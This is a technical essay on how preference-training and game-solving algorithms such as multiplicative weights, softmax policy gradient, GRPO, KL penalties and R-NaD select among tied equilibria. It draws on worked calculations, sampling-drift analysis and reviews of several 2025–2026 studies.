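A small urn can move far from this resting point. Suppose it holds 30 soup balls and 20 omelette balls, there are no crackers, and r is zero. Each comparison of soup with omelette is a fair coin flip that changes one label, so one of the dishes eventually disappears, after about 1,700 rounds on average. In a tied game like this, a dish's chance of taking over equals its initial share, which is 60% for soup.

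Mutations prevent this loss from being permanent. If they occur in 2% of rounds and produce both labels equally often, then by a standard approximation at least 90% of the balls in a 50-ball urn carry the same label about 40% of the time. In a 5,000-ball urn with the same mutation rate, the share of soup stays between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Each comparison changes at most one ball, so the number of balls acts like the inverse of a learning rate. In a small urn, where each step is large, nearly all the balls often carry one label even though the average composition is an even split.

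### When training is a coordination game

Preference training becomes a coordination game only if policies earn more by matching each other, so adding more policies is not enough. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train several policies at once and reward each for producing a response that raters prefer to those of all the others. With n identical policies and no penalty, each wins 1/n of the time. Because the policies compete for a fixed total reward, they can't all gain by settling on the same answer.

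Suppose two models work together, one writing dates as numbers and the other reading them. They succeed if both use the same order, day first or month first, and fail otherwise. The two conventions have the same payoff and the same risk, and both are strict equilibria. If the writer puts the day first more than half the time, the reader does better by assuming that order, and the writer then does better by using it more often. Training that starts close enough to one convention is therefore likely to end there. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium make up its basin of attraction.

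Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, measured these basins for two players who learn by policy gradient, each repeatedly adjusting its policy in the direction that raises its own payoff. The researchers used the Stag Hunt, which has the same structure as the shopping example, in that cooperation pays best but is risky. Each player's policy is a single probability of cooperating, so the researchers could test a 21 by 21 grid of starting points. Ordinary policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of them.

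They then added a correction for learning. One part estimates how a player's current policy will affect that player's own later updates, and the other estimates how it will affect the opponent's. With both parts, the cooperative basin grew to 42.6% of the grid. It gained starting points mostly along the old boundary between the basins and lost none. The opponent part accounted for the whole gain, since the own-learning part alone gave the same result as ordinary policy gradient. The correction also makes the early updates larger, but ordinary policy gradient with a learning rate raised to match still reached cooperation from only 27.2% of starting points.

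The effect was larger in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can gain in the short run by betraying the other. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8% of 100 runs. The full correction raised this to 37%, and using only the part about the opponent raised it to 32%.

The correction doesn't disappear at an equilibrium, so leaving it on changes where learning settles. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore suggest switching it off once the players enter the desired basin of attraction, and prove that ordinary policy gradient then converges to the original equilibrium. In a separate Stag Hunt test with 80 runs per method, 42.5% of runs reached cooperation when the correction faded out, 41.25% when it stayed on, and 31.25% without it.

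The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. In a cooking game in which two cooks must pass ingredients to each other, the median score over 25 runs was zero for every method. The version with only the opponent part had the highest average, 4.77 against 3.10 for the ordinary method, but nearly all of that average came from one run that scored 117. In a neural version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every run of every method ended in mutual betrayal.

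Correcting for an opponent's learning would not help to choose between soup and omelette. When they are the only responses and they tie, each player's payoff is 0.5 whatever either player does, so the average gradient and the average correction are both zero. Shcherbinin and colleagues call an equilibrium stable only if the gradient points back towards it from every nearby policy. A zero gradient does not point towards either dish, so neither has a basin of attraction.

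## What theory says about where training ends

When soup and the omelette tie, payoffs don't push a policy towards either. We can still calculate exactly where training ends in simple models, in which each response has its own freely adjustable probability and every update uses the true preference table. There, the end point depends on the starting or reference policy and on the algorithm. The learning rate has little effect unless updates are large or rely on noisy votes.

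### A shrinking KL penalty

As the weight β of a KL penalty shrinks to zero, the penalized game's single equilibrium approaches whichever equilibrium of the unpenalized game is nearest to the reference policy. The proof below is a direct calculation, not taken from a paper.

Call the penalized equilibrium π_β, and let q be any true equilibrium. If one player uses π_β, the other can't gain by switching from π_β to q, so

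payoff(q, π_β) − β · KL(q, reference) + β · KL(π_β, reference) ≤ 0.5

But q is a true equilibrium, so payoff(q, π_β) is at least 0.5. The inequality can then hold only if

KL(π_β, reference) ≤ KL(q, reference)

For every β, the penalized equilibrium is therefore at least as close to the reference as any true equilibrium.

It remains to show that the limit is itself a true equilibrium. A player who switches from π_β to a single response y can't gain either. The divergence of "always y" from the reference is log(1/reference(y)), so the payoff of y against π_β is at most

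0.5 + β · log(1/reference(y))

If the reference gives every response some probability, the second term vanishes as β shrinks, and in the limit no response beats the policy more than half the time. The limiting policy is therefore a true equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is closer to the reference. The nearest equilibrium is unique because the set of equilibria is convex and the KL divergence is strictly convex.

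In the original dinner game, with a reference of 60% soup, 20% omelette and 20% crackers, the nearest equilibrium has a divergence of 0.22 from it. The penalized equilibrium at β = 0.1 has a divergence of 0.12, because it still gives crackers a probability of 3.3%. With a uniform reference, the limit is the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

The principle is older than preference training. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, traces it to Weed's work on linear programming and Cuturi's on optimal transport. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proposes a similar procedure for selecting an equilibrium in zero-sum games, in which players learn quickly while their exploration rates fall slowly to zero. Exploration acts like a penalty for moving away from the uniform policy, so if the players in a preference game explore equally, this procedure would select the maximum-entropy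 equilibrium.

Developers can also reach a true equilibrium without shrinking β. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, solve the penalized game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. They assume that some true equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. They prove that the policy converges to a true equilibrium and that its KL distance from the assumed equilibrium never rises. The theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium the policy reaches, but a property of multiplicative updates determines which one.

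### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights is an update that multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its payoff:

new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · payoff(y, π))

Here η is the learning rate. The optimistic version updates the policy using the most recent payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. This matters when responses beat each other in a cycle, because the plain version then circles the equilibria instead of settling.

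In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyze the optimistic version in preference games with a full-support equilibrium, one that gives every response positive probability. They prove that the equilibrium nearest to the policy never changes during training. If training converges, it must therefore end at the equilibrium nearest to the starting policy.

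The proof uses the fact that every response in such a game ties with every equilibrium. No response can score more than 0.5 against an equilibrium q. The full-support equilibrium scores exactly 0.5 against q, and this score is an average over every response, so no response can score less than 0.5 either. Therefore q scores exactly 0.5 against every policy.

Now consider the weighted sum of log-probabilities Σ q(y) · log π(y). An update adds η times the payoff of q, which is 0.5η, and subtracts the logarithm of the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both amounts are the same for every equilibrium. For any two equilibria q₁ and q₂, the quantity

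Σ (q₁(y) − q₂(y)) · log π(y)

therefore never changes. With infinitesimally small steps, the added and subtracted amounts cancel, so each weighted sum stays constant by itself.

The KL divergence KL(q, π) equals Σ q(y) · log q(y) minus the weighted sum Σ q(y) · log π(y). Training doesn't change the first term, and each update changes the weighted sum by the same amount for every equilibrium q. This distance therefore changes by the same amount for every equilibrium, so the nearest one stays the nearest. If the policy converges to an equilibrium, its distance from that equilibrium falls to zero. The nearest equilibrium is at least as close, so it must be the same one. This holds for any learning rate, so the learning rate can affect whether and how fast training converges, but not which equilibrium it reaches.

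The argument applies to any update that multiplies probabilities by an exponential function of the payoffs against some policy. The resets in *COMAL* have this form, so under that paper's assumption they also lead to the equilibrium nearest the starting model. Leal conjectures the same result for a related method with a moving reference and tests it in simulations.

### An example with four responses

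Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the votes, and a fourth ties with each of them. As before, the equilibria are the even mixture of the first three, the policy that always gives the fourth, and every blend of the two. Training starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3.

The conserved quantity here is the ratio of the geometric mean of the first three probabilities to the fourth. The geometric mean starts at (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.2 and the fourth probability starts at 0.3, so the ratio is two thirds. At an equilibrium the first three probabilities are equal, so each must be two thirds of the fourth. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the only such equilibrium is (2/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/3).

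Different algorithms can lead to different equilibria from the same start. *Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, 2018) describes multiplicative weights as one of a family of methods called mirror descent, which differ in how they measure the length of a step. Multiplicative weights uses the KL divergence, and another method in the family uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

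Anagnostides and Penna (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections*, study optimistic Euclidean steps in games where players may choose any numbers, not just probabilities. They prove that the players end at the equilibrium closest to their starting point in straight-line distance, for any learning rate below a limit set by the payoff matrix.

In the four-response example, Euclidean steps never change the fourth response's probability, because its payoff always equals the average of the four payoffs. The other three probabilities approach equal shares of the remaining 0.7. With small steps, the probabilities stay valid, so the result for unrestricted numbers applies.

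| Method | Each of the first three | Fourth | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | 22.2% | 33.3% | 0.105 |
| Optimistic Euclidean steps | 23.3% | 30.0% | 0.108 |
| Shrinking KL penalty, uniform reference | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.122 |

The penalized method would also end at (2/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/3) if its reference were the starting policy. Chen and colleagues note that Euclidean steps are impractical for neural networks because they require projecting the policy back onto valid probabilities whenever a step produces invalid ones.

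### Whether training converges

A rule about where convergent runs end is useful only if runs converge. Chen and colleagues prove that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in games with a full-support equilibrium if the learning rate times the largest margin is below 0.5. No margin exceeds 0.5, so any learning rate below 1 meets this condition.

After an initial phase, which may be long, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks exponentially. Halving the smallest probability in the final equilibrium can multiply the paper's bound on the length of this phase by 64, although the bound isn't tight.

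*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) removes the full-support condition. The policy always converges to some equilibrium if the learning rate is below 1/(3L), where L measures how quickly payoffs change with the policies. In a preference game, L is the largest margin, which is at most 1/2, so any learning rate below 2/3 is enough.

Orabona points out an apparent gap in an earlier proof by Mertikopoulos and colleagues, which required a smoothness property that the KL divergence lacks where a probability reaches zero. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the argument that covers this case. The theorem doesn't identify the equilibrium or guarantee a speed of convergence. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

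Without optimism, the four-response example ends differently. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that plain multiplicative weights converges to a full-support equilibrium only if it starts there. A direct calculation using the conserved quantity also shows that each update moves the policy away from every equilibrium by the same positive amount, and that these amounts add up without limit.

One of the equilibria is "always give the fourth response", and the policy's distance from it is the negative logarithm of the fourth response's probability. That probability therefore falls towards zero, even though the fourth response ties with every other response. It falls slowly when the learning rate is small. At a rate of 0.1, halving the probability would take about 190,000 updates at the initial speed.

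This difference matters because, as Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues point out, two preference-training methods called iterative IPO and SPPO use plain multiplicative weights.

A method can also approach the equilibrium set without settling on any one equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average past behavior. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that a player's average policy never settles if it starts outside a set of equilibria that has positive volume and contains only full-support policies. A preference game can't have such a set, because if its equilibria filled a positive volume, all responses would tie, and policies that always give one response would be equilibria too. Moon's theorem therefore doesn't rule out convergence to a single equilibrium in preference games.

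### Discarded responses leave a trace

Most prompts have some responses that nobody would choose, such as gibberish, and no equilibrium gives them any probability. The full-support condition then fails, and multiplicative weights may not end at the equilibrium nearest to where they started. The following example is again a direct calculation.

Suppose soup and the omelette still tie, but 90% of raters prefer soup to crackers and only 60% prefer the omelette to crackers. Every mixture of soup and omelette is an equilibrium. Write a, b and c for the probabilities of soup, omelette and crackers. With infinitesimally small steps, multiplicative weights gives

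rate of change of log a = 0.4c

rate of change of log b = 0.1c

The logarithm of a rises four times as fast as b's, so a/b⁴ stays constant. From a uniform start, this constant is (1/3)/(1/3)⁴ = 27. Crackers have disappeared by the end, so a + b = 1 and a = 27b⁴. Solving these equations gives about 61.2% soup and 38.8% omelette, whereas the equilibrium nearest to a uniform start is an even split.

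Soup gains on the omelette only while the policy still suggests crackers, but it keeps that gain after the crackers disappear. A model that starts with many bad responses can therefore end with a very uneven split. If training starts with 98% crackers, 1% soup and 1% omelette, it ends with about 97% soup and 3% omelette, even though the two dishes tie.

With a uniform reference, shrinking the KL penalty instead leads to the even split. The ratio of soup to omelette in the penalized equilibrium is exp(0.3c/β). As β shrinks, c falls much faster than β, so the ratio approaches 1. It is about 1.12 at β = 0.1 and 1.02 at β = 0.05.

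Resetting the reference restores part of the trace, because each new reference preserves the gains from the previous round. With β fixed at 0.1 and a uniform start, repeated resets end at about 53% soup and 47% omelette. This is a counterexample to the general form of Leal's conjecture, which predicts an even split. The conjecture still holds for multiplicative updates in preference games with a full-support equilibrium, if training converges.

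The learning rate affects this example only through the size of the steps. Small steps closely follow the continuous path and end near 61.2% soup. A learning rate of 1 ends at 62.4%, and a rate of 10 ends at about 75% because its first few updates use payoffs from when crackers were still common and so overshoot.

This kind of trace depends on comparisons that a single score per response can't represent. If soup and the omelette had equal scores, they would beat crackers equally often. Multiplicative weights would then raise both without changing their initial ratio.

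### Softmax policy gradient and the leading answer

Softmax policy gradient makes each response's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and adjusts the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that this method inevitably concentrates probability on one of several equally good answers.

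Their theorem uses the advantage of an answer, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. With infinitesimally small steps, the score of answer i rises at a rate of p(i) · advantage(i), so

rate of change of log(p(i)/p(j)) = p(i) · advantage(i) − p(j) · advantage(j)

The factor p(i) appears because the policy produces a common answer more often and so reinforces it more often. If two answers have the same positive advantage, the ratio of their probabilities shifts further toward the more common one. Multiplicative weights has no such factor. It changes the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so the ratio stays constant when the rewards are equal.

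The equation is correct, but the paper makes the stronger claim that the collapse is exponential, inevitable, and independent of the optimization algorithm and of any KL penalty. It attributes the collapse to a feedback loop in which a rise in the leader's probability makes its updates larger, and larger updates raise its probability faster. This loop requires a lasting advantage. A direct calculation, not in the paper, shows what happens without one.

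Suppose A and B earn the same reward, a third answer C earns Δ less, and c is the probability of C. The advantage of both A and B is then Δ · c, so

rate of change of log(p(A)/p(B)) = Δ · c · (p(A) − p(B))

As training removes C, the advantage that drives A and B apart disappears too. Applying the same equation to C gives

rate of change of c = −Δ · c² · [(1 − c)² + p(A)² + p(B)²]

Late in training, the bracket lies between 1.5 and 2, so c shrinks roughly as one over training time (the learning rate times the number of updates). The shared advantage shrinks in the same way.

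The odds of A over B therefore grow only as a power of time. When A and B are almost equally likely, the gap between their probabilities grows as the cube root of time. Once A dominates, the odds grow as the square root of time.

For example, suppose the policy starts with 44% A, 36% B and 20% C, and Δ = 1. The split between A and B then starts at 55 to 45. It reaches 75 to 25 at a training time of about 550, 90 to 10 at about 8,900, and 99 to 1 at about 1.2 million. In this idealized model A eventually displaces B, but the last stages are so slow that a real run would probably stop first.

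Under the theorem's own equation, even an answer with a higher reward doesn't take over exponentially. If there are only two answers and one earns Δ more, its odds grow at most linearly, by up to 2Δ per unit of training time, whereas under multiplicative weights they grow exponentially. According to the paper's abstract, the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in rewards, which describes multiplicative weights. If this were true of softmax policy gradient, tied answers would not separate.

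GRPO is closer to softmax policy gradient than to multiplicative weights, but it usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the sampled group. If rewards are pass or fail and the groups are large, the shared advantage becomes √(c/(1 − c)). It still shrinks in inverse proportion to training time, but it is twice as large as without the division. Once one answer dominates, the odds grow roughly in proportion to time, which is faster than without the division but still not exponential.

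A KL penalty changes where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. Suppose A and B are two equally preferred options. If the policy favors A over B more than the reference policy does, A's reward after the penalty falls below B's, which pushes the policy back toward the reference.

Sinha and colleagues write that KL penalties oppose the collapse and soften its effects. The penalty has a stronger effect when A and B are exactly tied, because the penalized optimum keeps them at the reference's ratio for any positive β.

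The paper's experiments do show strong concentration. In one, a policy moves across a grid to either of two endpoints with equal rewards. There are 35 paths to the first endpoint and 7 to the second. GRPO with a bonus for randomness ended at the first endpoint in nearly 100% of samples. Choosing evenly among all 42 paths would have given 83%, so the difference in the number of paths doesn't fully explain the result.

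The theorem doesn't fully explain it either, because the theorem assumes that each endpoint has its own score, whereas this policy chooses one move at a time and different paths share moves. GRPO also learns from random samples, and the sampling noise can separate tied answers even when the average update is zero. The paper's proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's probability.

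### Sampling noise

In real training, votes and sampled responses vary by chance. Suppose A and B are the only answers and tie exactly, so each vote is a fair coin flip, and each multiplicative weights update uses n new votes. The calculation below doesn't come from a paper.

Let p be the probability of A and z its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If A wins a share w of the n votes, the estimated payoffs of A and B differ by w − 0.5, so the update is

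change in z = η · (w − 0.5)

The average change is zero. The variance of w is 1/(4n), so the variance of the change is η²/(4n). It is proportional to the square of the learning rate η and inversely proportional to the batch size n, which is the number of votes per update.

To first order in η, the changes in z leave p unchanged on average. A term proportional to η² pulls p slightly towards one half. For example, with p = 0.75, η = 1 and n = 64, one update lowers p by 0.02 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

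Over T updates, the random changes add up to give z a standard deviation of (η/2) · √(T/n). Suppose p starts at 50% and each batch has 64 votes. After 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 1, about 27% of runs give one of the answers more than 90% of the probability. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 updates, which is the same training time, only about 0.04% do. Increasing the batch size to 640 instead of lowering the learning rate has the same effect.

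These random changes resemble neutral drift in genetics, in which a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers becomes more or less common by chance. In a population with N copies of a gene, the change in a variant's frequency p over one generation has mean zero and variance p(1 − p)/N. In multiplicative weights, the variance of the change in p is approximately η²p²(1 − p)²/(4n), so n/η² plays a role similar to that of N.

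But the long-run outcomes differ. A neutral gene variant eventually disappears or takes over the whole population, and its chance of taking over equals its initial frequency. The urn in the voting model behaves the same way when there are no mutations. Under multiplicative weights, neither answer's weight ever reaches exactly zero, and z wanders further and further from its start.

The initial lead therefore matters less over time. If A starts at 75%, it is still ahead after the 1,000 updates in about 71% of runs, and this share approaches 50% as training continues.

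Nothing in the unpenalized game counteracts this. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, for a class of games that includes exact ties, the expected distance from each equilibrium never decreases under mirror descent with noisy but unbiased payoffs.

Softmax policy gradient is less noisy when one answer dominates. If each vote is on a response sampled from the policy, and a win counts as +0.5 and a loss as −0.5, the variance of the change in z is η²p(1 − p)/n. This is about 25 times smaller at a 99 to 1 split than at an even split, because the policy rarely samples the less common answer. A run that drifts to such a split therefore tends to stay near it for a long time.

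A KL penalty keeps the noise from accumulating. Zhou and colleagues show that noisy updates don't change how fast their algorithm converges, but add an error that scales with the variance of the noise. When two answers are tied, each update of that algorithm moves their log-odds a fraction ηβ of the way back to their value under the reference policy.

With η = 1, β = 0.1, batches of 64 votes and an even reference, p then stays between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, however long training continues. Lowering the learning rate narrows this range.

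Reusing votes makes the drift larger. The example with 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 1 used 64,000 new votes. If developers have 6,400 votes and go through them ten times, any accidental majority pushes z in the same direction on every pass. One answer then ends above 90% for about 73% of datasets, up from 27%.

The order of the votes doesn't matter in this model, because the final log-odds depend only on how many votes each answer won. If the random seed only shuffled the data, two runs with the same votes and different seeds would end at the same policy after the same number of full passes.

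These calculations assume exact ties, independent votes and a separate score for each answer. They also leave out momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. In a neural network, all prompts share the same weights, so an accidental majority on one prompt can change the answers to others, and the order of the data can affect the result. The formulas show how learning rate and batch size should affect the drift, but not how large the drift will be in a real language model.

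## Simulations on games whose equilibria are all known

Simulations can test the previous section's calculations if the games are small enough for researchers to work out every equilibrium in advance. Two simulation studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the role of chance. Leal ran standard game-solving algorithms and found that the random seed did not affect which equilibrium they reached. Lochab, Li and Zhang, in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trained a tiny policy with GRPO and found that runs with different seeds could end on different responses. The studies used different update rules and differed in whether the updates relied on random samples.

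### Six solvers and six games

Leal compared six algorithms for zero-sum games. Three of them, CFR (counterfactual regret minimization), CFR+ and fictitious play, return an average of the policies they have played. CFR, a standard method for poker, keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the policy did. It plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero and gives later policies more weight in the average.

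The other three algorithms, plain multiplicative weights, magnetic mirror descent and R-NaD (Regularized Nash Dynamics), return their last policy. Magnetic mirror descent adds a pull towards a fixed reference policy, which was uniform in these tests. R-NaD, which was used to train the Stratego program DeepNash, adds the same pull but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, much as *COMAL* does. These three are closer to language-model practice, since developers usually release a policy from the end of training.

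In one of the six games, a player has three actions. The payoffs of the first two depend on what the opponent does, while the third is safe and earns the same amount against any opponent. In equilibrium, the player chooses the second action twice as often as the first and the safe action the rest of the time, so the equilibria are the policies (p, 2p, 1 − 3p) with p between 0 and 1/3. The maximum-entropy equilibrium has p = 0.218, which gives the three actions probabilities of 21.8%, 43.6% and 34.6%.

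A similar game has four actions and a two-dimensional set of equilibria. The third game is Kuhn poker, in which two players each receive one card from a three-card deck and can make a single bet. Its equilibria differ in how often the first player bluffs. The other three games have symmetric equilibrium sets and served as controls.

The table gives the probability of the first action in the two matrix games and of bluffing in Kuhn poker.

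| Game | Maximum-entropy equilibrium | R-NaD | CFR | CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.332 |
| Four actions | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.332 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.201 | 0.180 | did not converge | 0.068 | 0.203 |

R-NaD matched the maximum-entropy equilibrium in both matrix games, but the averaging methods gave the safe actions too little probability. In the three-action game, fictitious play almost never chose the safe action. It closely matched the maximum-entropy equilibrium in Kuhn poker, however, and Leal can't explain this exception.

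R-NaD, CFR and CFR+ reached the same equilibrium in each of the three symmetric games. In two of those games, the uniform starting policy is already the maximum-entropy equilibrium, so the methods stayed there. Their agreement in those two games is weak evidence that they select equilibria in the same way.

More computation did not bring CFR+ closer to the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In the three-action game, its value of p rose from 0.272 after 2,000 iterations to 0.283 after 200,000, while the amount a perfect opponent could gain against it kept falling. The cause of this drift is unknown. A common explanation is that CFR methods ignore actions with negative regret, but it failed when Leal tested it. Replacing that rule with an exponential one that gives every action some probability increased the drift, with p reaching 0.334.

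Plain multiplicative weights never converged in games where it didn't start at an equilibrium, as the theory predicts. Magnetic mirror descent failed in the same games because its pull towards the reference was too weak. Leal found that weakening the pull in Kuhn poker moved the result towards maximum entropy, but that the policy became much easier to exploit below a strength of about 0.2. The earlier proof about a shrinking KL penalty assumes an exact solution for each penalized game. A solver that takes finite steps overshoots by an amount that grows with the square of the learning rate, while the penalty's correction grows only linearly, so a weaker penalty needs smaller steps.

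### 180 random games

Leal generated 180 random games to test whether the pattern held beyond hand-built examples. Each combined a two-by-two contest with one, two or three safe actions. R-NaD converged in all 180 games and CFR+ in 162. In those 162 games, R-NaD always reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium to within 0.0006, while CFR+ ended at a lower entropy in 94% of them.

Leal attributes the few ties to games whose maximum-entropy equilibrium lies on the edge of the equilibrium set. No such games exist, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as an unused action first gains probability. The ties may instead come from games that happened to be nearly symmetric.

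R-NaD failed to converge in about half the games at a fixed learning rate of 1, so Leal had to scale the rate to the size of each game's payoffs. According to Leal, this scaling did not change which equilibrium R-NaD selected when it converged.

Leal also reran R-NaD and CFR+ on the three-action game with four seeds and found no variation to five decimal places. As Leal points out, this follows from the design, because the solvers compute exact payoffs and always start from the uniform policy, so no step uses a random number. The experiment rules out hidden randomness in the code but can't show how much seeds matter when payoffs come from samples.

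The choice of equilibrium had small practical effects. All equilibria earn the same against a perfect opponent, so Leal tested them against opponents who folded or called too often. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's equilibrium did at least as well as CFR+'s against all 25 such opponents, but its advantage was never more than 0.0181 per game. In each of the two matrix games in the table, CFR+'s equilibrium did better against 17 of 25 opponents.

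### Testing the conjecture

Leal conjectures that R-NaD always ends at the equilibrium nearest to its initial reference. The random games are an easy test because the opponent's only equilibrium in each game uses both of its actions, so all of the first player's equilibria earn the same amount against any given opposing policy. The conserved quantity from the previous section therefore exists, and any multiplicative update that converges must end at the nearest equilibrium. The perfect match confirms this for R-NaD, but it is little evidence about games where the first player's equilibria earn different amounts against some opposing policies.

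The condition fails in the earlier example where soup beats crackers more often than the omelette does. Resetting the reference with β fixed at 0.1 led to 53% soup instead of the even split that the conjecture predicts. The end point changes when the calculation is repeated from the same uniform start with other values of β.

| Penalty weight β | Soup | Omelette |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
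| 0.1 | 53% | 47% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 61% | 39% |

With a weak penalty, the first round removes almost all the crackers, so soup has little chance to gain from beating them more often. With a strong penalty, crackers disappear over many rounds and soup gains a little in each. The policy then closely follows the path of multiplicative weights with small steps, which ends at 61.2% soup. The conjecture involves only the reference, so it can't account for the effect of the penalty's strength.

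The results from Kuhn poker also suggest that the conjecture isn't exact. From a uniform start, R-NaD bluffed 18.0% of the time instead of the predicted 20.1%. Leal attributes the gap to entropy being almost flat near its maximum, and R-NaD did reach 99.7% of the highest possible entropy. But a method that found the nearest equilibrium exactly would still reach the maximum. Kuhn poker includes actions that no equilibrium uses, such as folding the best card, and these may have a lasting effect on the result, as crackers do.

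Leal then varied how often the initial reference bet, from 10% to 90% of the time. The selected bluffing rate ranged from 8% to 18%, and every result was an exact equilibrium. For moderate changes, the selected rate moved in the same direction as the nearest equilibrium's rate. At the extremes, it fell while the nearest equilibrium's rate kept rising. The initial reference clearly affects the outcome, but the nearest-equilibrium rule predicts that effect only roughly in this game.

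### GRPO with three correct tokens

Lochab and colleagues trained a policy that produces a single token from a list of 20. Three tokens are correct and have a reward of 1, while the other 17 have a reward of 0, so any policy that produces only correct tokens is optimal. Each token has its own score, and there is no KL penalty. They trained the policy for 300 steps, with five seeds from each of three starting points.

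| Starting shares among the correct tokens | Runs won by each token |
|---|---|
| 57%, 29%, 14% | 5, 0, 0 |
| 41%, 32%, 27% | 5, 0, 0 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 3, 1, 1 |

The policy collapsed in all 15 runs. The remaining entropy among the correct tokens was 16% of the maximum after the most unequal start and 32% after the mildly unequal one. These figures correspond to the winning token having roughly 96% and 90% of the correct tokens' probability.

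Five runs per start is a small sample, but it is informative about the mildly unequal start. If a token's chance of winning equaled its initial share, as it does for a neutral gene variant, the leader would win all five runs only about 1% of the time, so GRPO evidently favors the leader by more than its initial share. But a leader that won only 55% of runs in the long run would still win five out of five about 5% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish that the leader always wins. The 3, 1, 1 split is consistent with each token having an equal chance, which would produce that pattern in about a quarter of such experiments.

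Lochab and colleagues explain the collapse in four steps, beginning with sampling bias. At each training step, GRPO samples a group of tokens, and more probable tokens appear more often. Even equally likely tokens rarely appear equally often. If a group of nine samples contains only the three correct tokens, and these are equally likely, each appears exactly three times only 8.5% of the time.

GRPO then amplifies the imbalance. Every correct sample in a group receives the same advantage, so a token that appears four times receives twice the total advantage of one that appears twice. In the third step, the favored token appears even more often in later groups, and the tokens' probabilities diverge. On average, the log-ratio of two correct tokens' probabilities grows at a rate proportional to the difference between those probabilities, as in the earlier equation for softmax policy gradient.

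The paper concludes that the gap grows faster and faster. Like Sinha and colleagues' similar claim, this conclusion would require a lasting advantage, but GRPO's advantages are zero whenever every sample in a group is correct.

Finally, a token can become so rare that GRPO seldom samples it. In groups of eight, a token with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% in fewer than 1%. When the token doesn't appear, GRPO doesn't reinforce it, and its probability falls as the sampled correct tokens gain. Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible, although a token at 0.1% would still appear in about one in 125 groups and would gain if that group also contained a wrong token. Still, a run of 300 steps leaves little time for it to recover.

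The paper compares the process to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same color. The comparison captures the role of early luck but understates the collapse, because the colors in a standard Pólya urn settle at random intermediate shares. A color that starts at 57% ends at 57% on average.

Lochab and colleagues also write that GRPO amplifies whichever token appeared most often in the first batch. But their experiment doesn't isolate the first batch's effect, and later batches can reverse a small early lead.

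### When the seed matters

The two studies reach different conclusions about seeds for two reasons. First, exact calculations preserve a perfectly balanced start, whereas random samples disturb it. Second, GRPO amplifies a lead that one tied response gains over another, while multiplicative updates such as R-NaD's do not. The table below combines these differences for correct responses that tie exactly and score equally well against every other response, with no KL penalty. Leal's R-NaD runs correspond to the top-left cell, although they used more complicated games. Lochab and colleagues' runs correspond to the bottom-right cell.

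| Update | Exact payoffs | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | The initial ratios never change | The ratios wander, and the seed matters more as training continues |
| Softmax policy gradient, GRPO | A leader slowly gains, but a perfect balance stays balanced | A leader usually wins, and from a perfect balance the seed picks the winner |

A starting model rarely gives two responses exactly equal probabilities. The random seed matters most when one response's initial lead over the other is small compared with the sampling noise.

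### Two answers under random and majority-vote rewards

Models with only two answers make the effect of the starting point easier to see. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a policy's entropy rises or falls when the reward contains no information. The policy chooses between two answers and receives a random reward of 0 or 1, whichever answer it gives. An indifferent population that flips coins would give the same kind of feedback.

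They found that the answer depends on the starting policy. If one answer has probability p, entropy falls on average when

1 + (1 − 2p) · log(p/(1 − p)) > 0

This condition holds when p is between 17.6% and 82.4%. Outside that range, entropy rises on average. The researchers checked this by simulating GRPO without clipping, which normally limits how far one update can change a probability. They ran ten trials from a fairly even start and ten from a lopsided one, and entropy rose only from the lopsided start.

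This happens because random rewards are equally likely to move the log-odds in either direction. Entropy is highest at an even split, so near there a move in either direction lowers it. At a lopsided split, a move towards the middle raises entropy by more than an equal move outwards lowers it.

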